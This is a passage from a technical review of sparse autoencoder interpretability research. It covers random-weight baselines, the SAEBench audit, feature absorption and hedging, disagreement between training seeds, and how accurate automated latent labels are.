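where r is the random start and u is a perpendicular direction that training can choose. A feature direction in 2,304 dimensions is almost certainly close to perpendicular to r, so training can point u along it. The latent's cosine with the feature is then about 0.6, compared with a typical 0.02 for a random direction.

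Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the SAE's 73,728 directions could exactly match a given feature direction. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed through "vanishingly small adjustments" to nearly fixed directions. The calculation rules out an exact match, but a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and one-latent probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Even that limit allows a learned component of 0.31, about 15 times the value expected by chance.

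Small movements of the decoder directions were worth testing because an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most of those directions had turned only a little. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly finds that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoders of separately trained SAEs are barely more alike than random ones.

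The encoder matters even more to the comparison, because labelling and probing depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Chanin showed this on a Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its decoder directions, so that each latent added another latent's direction. In a second control, Chanin gave the whole SAE random weights and set its threshold to keep the same L0. The tests come from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE benchmarks.

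| Test | Original SAE | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the decoder left the first three scores unchanged, so those tests depend only on the encoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good scores on these tests are little evidence about random latents. The proper random baseline here is the SAE with a frozen encoder, which the trained SAE clearly beat, 0.85 to 0.73 with five latents.

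The fully random SAE did worse than the original on all six tests, so training the SAE adds something. But on sparse probing the random SAE still scores 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the original and 0.5 for guessing, so it keeps two thirds of the original's advantage. The language model itself is still trained, and random projections of its activations carry much of what it has learned. Comparing a probing score only with 0.5 therefore credits the SAE with information that was already easy to read from the activations.

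The causal editing result is the hardest of these to explain away, because editing uses the decoder and the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one on layer 12 of Gemma. For each kind of edit, RAVEL also trains a mask that selects which latents to change, so a combination of latents can succeed even if no single one isolates the fact. A score of 0.72 is therefore poor evidence that individual decoder directions are features of the model.

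When two SAEs get the same score, the test has failed to detect a difference between them, but one may still have much better directions than the other. So a trained SAE scoring the same as a random baseline is not evidence that its units aren't features. Frozen versions of TopK also did well on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's better recovery of known directions was an artefact of the artificial data. This goes too far, because if the tests can't distinguish good directions from poor ones, they can't show that TopK's directions in Gemma are poor.

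*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draws a broad conclusion and a narrower one. Its November 2026 abstract says that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Its discussion calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML also concludes only that current metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The experiments on Gemma and Llama support this narrower conclusion. The broad one relies on the artificial data, where three architectures failed under one group's settings.

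### Auditing SAEBench

A test that separates trained SAEs from random ones may still be too crude to show which of two trained SAEs is better. In May 2026, Chanin audited the six SAEBench tests by repeating them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking their scores as SAEs trained, and comparing those scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data.

The SCR test automates SHIFT, the method Marks and colleagues used against gender bias in a classifier. It removes a set number of latents and measures how much of the bias disappears. The TPP test removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, such as one for a particular profession, and checks whether classifiers for other professions are unaffected. In the table, "true recovery" means how closely an SAE's directions match the known ones, and a correlation of 1 would mean the test ranks SAEs perfectly.

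| Test | Variation between repeats | Correlation with true recovery | Score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2% | Not tested separately | Improves |
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | 0.48 to 0.87 | Improves |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | Can't be tested | Improves |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.5% | Can't be tested | Improves |
| SCR | 3–6% | −0.64 to 0.65 | Mostly worsens |
| TPP | 3–39% | −0.03 to 0.60 | Worsens if many latents are removed |

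Chanin recommends abandoning spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). With 10 latents removed, the usual setting, SCR scores fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs. With 500 removed, SAEs that recovered the true directions better tended to score worse on SCR. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the known directions, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at the usual setting. TPP scores at its usual setting barely correlated with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions.

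The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of 5 and tunes each classifier more carefully. Ordinary sparse probing also followed true recovery reasonably well, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. When the classifier could use 16 latents, it detected individual known features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

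Small differences are hard to interpret even on the better tests. Chanin estimates that two single runs of one-latent sparse probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The main reported gap between trained and frozen SAEs was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which reduces the noise, but their trained SAEs varied by about 0.026 from seed to seed.

Chanin also trained four closely related kinds of Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. The four kinds differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 scores. Of those seven, four measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes and one came from RAVEL. On several of the other scores, a different kind did best with each seed.

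Chanin could not check label accuracy or RAVEL against known directions, because artificial activations contain no words to label and no facts to edit. These two tests are the closest to the original argument for calling latents features, which relied on their recognisable meanings and on the effects of changing them.

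## Whether there is one correct set of latents

Even a latent with a clear meaning and a predictable effect might not appear in another SAE trained on the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks into smaller ones). If SAEs found such a set, the latents would not depend on the random seed or the chosen L0. Widening an SAE would add missing latents until the set was complete, without changing the existing ones.

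Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will approach the same latents under four conditions. The SAEs must have the same design and loss, the data must be representative, and training must get close to the best solution. The proof also assumes the condition in dispute, that there is only one best solution, apart from the order of the latents.

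### Splitting and stitching

Base64 encodes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. One of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs had a single latent for base64 text, and a larger one had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it can be harmless. For example, a Gemma Scope SAE has one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and a person can easily recognise both.

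Other splits are harder to interpret. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations from a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For concepts with only two possible values, the SAEs tended to learn far more than two latents, with no clear interpretation.

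Splitting alone doesn't show whether a larger SAE contains information that a smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues tested this by copying latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method called stitching. A latent is novel if adding it lowers the reconstruction error, because it supplies information the smaller SAE was missing. If adding it raises the error, it duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues call this a reconstruction latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

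Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2 small's residual stream, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the best cut-off was 0.4.

Comparing two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536, shows that the smaller one is incomplete. In the larger SAE, 657 latents (43%) are novel, meaning they have no close match in the smaller one. Adding them all to the smaller SAE lowers its error by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.48 higher than the larger one's when this latent is inactive, and 0.77 higher when it is active. A much wider SAE might still be complete.

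Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE has combined them because the sparsity penalty favours having fewer active latents. For example, a "blue square" latent lets the SAE use one active latent instead of two, but it represents nothing that "blue" and "square" don't already represent together. The penalty can likewise favour a single latent for "the" in physics text over separate latents for "the" and for physics.

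### Taking "Einstein" apart

If wide SAEs combine simpler units, it should be possible to separate those units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such breakdowns are informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's label from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs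 of similar size.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. If those directions were random, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would capture only about 5% of each, so the directions have a lot in common. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic.

However, directions can share parts even if the model treats each one as a unit. Suppose that the model's own direction for Einstein is

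d = ½(s + g + f + e)

where s, g and f are directions shared with other scientists, Germans and famous people, e belongs to Einstein alone, and all four are perpendicular and have length 1. A meta-SAE with meta-latents for s, g and f would recover 75% of d and find a sensible breakdown. It would miss e, the only part that separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. Related concepts may well overlap like this, because a later layer that looks for scientists can then read s without a separate rule for each person. A direction for "comma" might similarly contain one for "punctuation mark", since every comma is one.

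The same decoder direction would result if the model stored four separate features and the SAE bundled them because they all appear whenever a text mentions Einstein. The breakdown alone can't distinguish these cases. Testing whether later layers respond to the whole direction in a way that its parts don't explain would help. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE missed could be specific to each concept, or it could be ordinary reconstruction error.

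The meta-latent for a capital E gives some support to bundling, because starting with E has little to do with Einstein as a person but is true of every occurrence of his name.

### Absorption

Bundling of this kind can keep a latent from firing on inputs it seems to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter and a linear probe finds the letter in the activation.

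Latent 1085, which responds to the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. Removing everything except its S component had no significant effect, which shows that the latent had absorbed the first-letter information.

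Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. Suppose two perpendicular directions of length 1, s and t, represent "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". The activation is s + t on "short" and s on other S-words, ignoring whatever else they contain. An SAE could have one latent for each direction, or it could keep the first latent for s and give the second the merged direction (s + t)/√2, which also has length 1.

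| Word | Code with separate latents | L1 cost | Code with absorption | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S-word (s) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "short" (s + t) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, √2) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly. With absorption, "short" needs one active latent instead of two and the L1 norm of its code falls from 2 to √2, while neither number rises for other words. The encoder can produce these codes with the row s − t, which gives 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short", and the row √2t, which gives 0 and √2. The first latent then looks like a detector for S but detects only S-words other than "short".

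Training also favors absorption in SAEs without an L1 penalty. A JumpReLU SAE is trained with a fixed penalty for each active latent, so absorption halves the penalty for "short". In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k active latents to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial data.

The gain in sparsity depends on "short" never occurring without its first letter. If t could occur alone, the merged latent would add an s that wasn't there. When the researchers let the specific feature occur without the general one 5% of the time, absorption became partial. With both features present at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.67.

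Hierarchies also violate an assumption behind the mathematical case for a unique dictionary. The proof in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* requires every combination of features to occur, but the feature for the word "short" never occurs without the feature for "starts with S". In such cases, the sparsest dictionary is not the one a person would choose.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. However, these results all come from a spelling task, which offers unusually many chances for absorption because every word has a first letter. Absorption may be less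 common for other concepts.

Changing L0 didn't solve the problem. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many right ones. Raising L0 made them catch more of the right words but also fire on more wrong ones. The best L0 varied by letter.

Absorption can also change a latent's meaning as the SAE gets wider. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. The SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own latent.

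Matryoshka training reduces absorption by making the first latents reconstruct activations without help from later ones. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first and fails to fire on "short", no later latent can make up for it in that part of the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE also needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with BatchTopK's 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption is an artefact of the usual training objective and not a fundamental limit of SAEs.

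### Hedging in narrow SAEs

A narrower SAE has fewer specific latents to absorb the general ones, but it has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows that when an SAE has too few latents for all the features, it mixes pieces of the missing features into the latents it has. This requires only that the features be correlated, and it comes from the reconstruction error rather than the pressure towards sparsity.

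In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent but the data contain two perpendicular features of strength 1. The activation is f₁ in 30% of cases, f₁ + f₂ in 10%, and zero otherwise. If the latent points along f₁, it reconstructs f₁ alone perfectly but misses f₂ when both occur, for an average squared error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent points along f₁ + 0.3f₂. This direction adds a small error in the common case but reduces the larger error in the rare one. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because f₂ occurs only when the latent would be active anyway.

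If the second feature tends to occur without the first, the latent includes a negative component of the second feature's direction. In both cases, the latent does not represent a single feature, even though the data are a sparse sum of directions.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had contained pieces of the features that the new latents took over, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those pieces. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what chance and further training would produce. Every SAE showed some hedging across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was much worse at 4,096 latents and below.

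In one case, a new latent responded to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link stylesheets and other files.

Matryoshka SAEs are vulnerable to hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow. For related features, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. In an artificial example, the researchers made the two effects nearly cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inwards improved several benchmark scores, but the researchers don't expect any single setting to work for every latent.

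These results make it hard to find one correct width. Narrowing an SAE to avoid absorption increases hedging, and widening it to avoid hedging increases absorption. In the artificial data, an SAE with exactly one latent per feature recovered the features when they were merely correlated, but absorption still occurred when one feature implied another.

### Changing only the seed

SAEs of the same width can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights.

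Two SAEs could learn the same latents in a different order, so the researchers first matched the latents of one SAE to those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

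Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds increased, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

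Paulo and Belrose trained most of these SAEs on the outputs of MLP blocks. SAEs on the residual stream agreed even less than those on MLP outputs in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

Earlier studies had reported more agreement between training runs. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reported that their training was robust to the seed. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one GPT-2 SAE had a close match in another of the same size. Those studies used smaller SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that such SAEs agree with each other more than TopK SAEs do. Bricken and colleagues also used this design when they found similar latents in two separately trained transformers.

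Overlap fell as SAEs got wider and as k increased. This counts against the conjecture that a large enough dictionary would return a model's true features, because larger dictionaries should then agree more. But insufficient training may explain some of the decline, since wider SAEs need more data to converge and Paulo and Belrose used the same amount of data for every width. Longer training increased overlap.

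Ghosh and colleagues found a similar effect of training data in BatchTopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. They compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of latents had a strict match in the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction in these smaller runs was already close to that of the larger run, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents would stay the same with more training data.

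More training data may not completely remove the disagreement between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tracks TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream for up to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared in other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

### Whether to trust the latents that recur

One response to seed dependence is to trust only the latents that reappear across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives the best evidence for this approach. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each at layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, which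 also compares encoders.

The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared different kinds of SAE at the same layer and width:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
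| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their firing less often. Of the labels for unstable latents, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose labels more often described phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

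The researchers also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on benchmarks. Some of its latents became less typical during that training, which suggests that directions found in few runs can still help with reconstruction.

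Recurrence is limited evidence that a latent is correct, because every run has the same biases. The ReLU SAEs in the table are the most stable, yet their L1 penalty encourages absorption and shrinks the latents' values. If the "short" latent absorbs "starts with S" in every run, the faulty latent will be as stable as a correct one. Comparing runs can identify latents that depend on the seed, but not errors that consistently result from the loss function.

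Discarding unstable latents could also lose real information. Although few of them reappeared individually, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. In an artificial example, the researchers generated data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane. A feature with more than one dimension, such as the circle representing the days of the week, could cause the same ambiguity. The reproducible unit would then be the plane, since the choice of individual latents within it would be arbitrary.

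It is less clear that this explains the unstable latents in GPT-2. By the study's measure, they spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. That is far larger than a plane, and even if two SAEs both cover a region that large, most of its structure remains unspecified. The study presents this ambiguity only as one possible cause of the instability.

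### Concepts at several levels

Another response is that researchers were wrong to expect a single flat list of latents. For example, a model may use both the fact that a token is a comma and the fact that it is a punctuation mark. Paulo and Belrose favour a view of this kind, in which researchers look for useful ways to divide the activation space into categories that can be divided further. Bussmann and colleagues make a similar case for Matryoshka SAEs, which keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary.

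If concepts form a hierarchy, there could still be one correct set of latents, but it would have to include every level of the hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs don't yet provide such a set. Researchers choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that training doesn't guarantee the same latents across runs or sparsity levels.

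Other sciences also use categories at several levels, as an explanatory pluralist would expect. Chemists classify atoms by element when they study reactions and by isotope when they date rocks. They treat carbon as a real category even though it includes carbon-12 and carbon-14. By the same reasoning, a latent for base64 text could be a genuine unit even if a wider SAE divides it into three.

This comparison works better as a defense of feature splitting than of SAEs in general. Every isotope belongs to exactly one element, but a latent in a wide SAE may combine several latents from a narrow one, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". Absorption also leaves categories with arbitrary exceptions, as if chemists excluded one isotope from carbon because it had its own name. Finally, two laboratories that sort the same sample by isotope should get the same list, but Paulo and Belrose's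 two Pythia SAEs shared only 42% of their latents despite having the same width and training data.

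## Whether a latent can be given an accurate label

When training ends, a latent has an index and two vectors but no description. Researchers call latent 6510 a "starts with S" latent because they looked at the words that activate it. A person can label a few dozen latents this way. For the 12 million live latents in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model has to write the labels, and researchers need a way to tell which labels to trust.

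### How a model writes and scores labels

The usual method, automated interpretation, was first used on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, there were three steps:

1. The researchers collected passages that activated the neuron strongly, with its activation at each token.
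2. GPT-4 read these passages and wrote a short description of what activated the neuron.
3. GPT-4 then saw only the description and a set of passages, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The last step is known as simulation. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the best labels, those for the 0.6% of neurons that were well explained according to GPT-4's own scores. When one of these labels implied that its neuron would fire, the neuron fired only 64% of the time.

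Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE latents. For each latent, they gave the open model Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages with the active tokens marked, and the model wrote a label. For a latent that fired in phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the label described words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. EleutherAI, the group behind this work, reports that model-written labels resemble human-written ones.

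Simulation is expensive because the scoring model has to predict the latent's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced a cheaper test, detection, in which the model predicts only whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In another of their tests, fuzzing, some tokens in a passage are marked and the model predicts whether the latent fires on them. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama costs about $600 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation. Human ratings of 81 labels agreed about equally well with detection and simulation, and somewhat better with fuzzing.

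In these tests, latents scored significantly higher than neurons. However, Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same scores from an SAE whose decoder directions stayed close to random ones, so high scores don't show that an SAE has found anything special. A low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the labelling model missed it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore proposes ways to assess latents without writing labels.

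### Choosing the test passages

A label can be inaccurate because it has low precision or low recall. Its precision is the share of passages matching the label that activate the latent, and its recall is the share of passages activating the latent that match the label.

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of a million passages. It fires strongly on 100 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on the other 900, most of which are about other landmarks. The table compares two possible labels.

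| | "The Golden Gate Bridge" | "Famous landmarks" |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that match the label | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matching passages on which the latent fires strongly | 100 | 100 |
| Matching passages on which it fires weakly | 90 | 800 |
| Precision | 95% | 45% |
| Recall | 19% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the 100 strongest passages and 100 random inactive ones | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 100 active passages of all strengths and 100 random inactive ones | 60% | 95% |

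The narrow label fits all the strongest activations but misses 810 of the 900 weak ones. A test can detect these misses only if it includes passages that activate the latent weakly. Testing across all activation strengths still makes the broad label look excellent, even though the latent is inactive on more than half of the passages that match it. The 1,100 false matches are so rare among the 999,000 inactive passages that a random sample of 100 will usually contain none.

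Paulo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real labels. When they gave Llama only the passages that activated a latent most strongly, its labels were more specific but failed more often on weak activations. When they gave it passages from the full range of activation strengths, some of its labels were too broad to be informative.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) makes the test harder for broad labels by choosing inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. In the example above, if all 100 inactive passages were about famous landmarks, the broad label's accuracy would fall from 95% to 45%. Absorption creates near misses of this kind. For example, "short" fails to activate a latent whose natural label is "starts with S".

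If a latent fires rarely enough, a test on random passages may contain none where it is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. In that case, a judge can get a perfect score by always predicting that the latent won't fire, whether the label is "Socrates" or something unrelated, such as "bananas".

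Paulo and colleagues avoid this by testing each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Their test can still miss a second trigger if it is much rarer than the first. If 95 of the 100 active passages mention Socrates and five mention Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" will be right on 195 of the 200 passages.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses a different test, in which a judge sees three passages, one each from the low, middle and high ranges of the latent's activity, and ranks them by activity using only the label. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. The test covers whether the label predicts how strongly the latent fires, as well as whether it fires. In a check on 80 artificial latents, the researchers compared each correct label with one that swapped the middle and high activations. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents, but for at most 22 on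 tests that measured only whether the latent fired.

### Giving more weight to the most active latents

An SAE's label score is usually a plain average over a sample of its latents, so a latent that is barely active counts as much as one that dominates the code. The same paper measures this difference with dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on an input:

dominance of latent i = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

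If three latents are active with values of 5, 3 and 2, their dominances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The researchers averaged each latent's dominance over many inputs and sorted the latents of each SAE into four groups. They tested more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. The table shows how often the judge ranked all three passages correctly for six of the seven kinds of SAE.

| SAE | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter |
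|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% |

Averaged over all the SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% and the other three quarters scored 64.1%, a statistically significant but small difference. The unweighted average is about 63.5%, so weighting by dominance would lower the score by less than two points, even if the top quarter supplied all of the activation. For BatchTopK, the same weighting would lower the score by more than four points. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference, possibly because the versions tested had a high L0.

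Dominant latents were also more redundant. The researchers called two latents redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Dominance measures only a latent's share of the SAE's code, although the paper describes dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. That share is a reasonable guide to how much of the reconstruction depends on a latent, but a poorer guide to how much the latent matters for a particular answer. In Sonnet's answer about Kobe Bryant, for example, the Lakers latent had a large effect although dozens of others were more active.

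### Coffee, coffins and other wrong labels

An average score doesn't show whether a particular label is right. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked individual labels for public SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels from the latents' activations.

Some labels described their latents well. A latent at layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. But a latent at layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed this latent, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

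In the second case, the latent behaved consistently but the label was wrong. Anyone who relied on the label to stop the model from discussing coffee would also have changed how it wrote about funerals. Similarly, a "Morocco" latent fired on other words containing "mor", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on photographic exposure. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are.

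One way to catch inaccurate labels is to have a language model write new text from the label and see whether the latent activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs. Text written from the label "web development instructions" didn't activate the latent, because the latent responded specifically to code in the Dart programming language. Another latent, labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. This test catches labels that are too broad, but a label that covers only one of a latent's triggers can still pass.

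Labels for abstract concepts are harder to check. Text that contains reasoning also tends to contain words like "therefore", so a latent that responds to such words can look like a latent for reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting tokens into text to see whether they activate the latent, and by having a language model search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning over the reasoning itself.

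Sometimes the label's format is the problem, because one short phrase can't describe two unrelated triggers. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi let a label have several components and had a model revise it repeatedly, exploring a tree of alternative versions. They report that both changes improved the labels. A label with several components could list Socrates and Los Angeles separately.

Even an accurate label may fail to identify a latent. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 101 latents shared the label "plural nouns". Knowing a latent's label narrowed the 722 to about seven candidates on average. McCann proposes testing whether a label can distinguish a latent from others that fire on similar text.

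Some of this repetition is harmless, because the latents labelled "plural nouns" came from 18 layers and the same information often persists from one layer to the next. But the annotators also noted differences that are missing from the labels, such as one latent that fired in algebra and another that fired in several languages. If a researcher reports that a model uses "the plural noun latent", readers need the latent's index to know which one.

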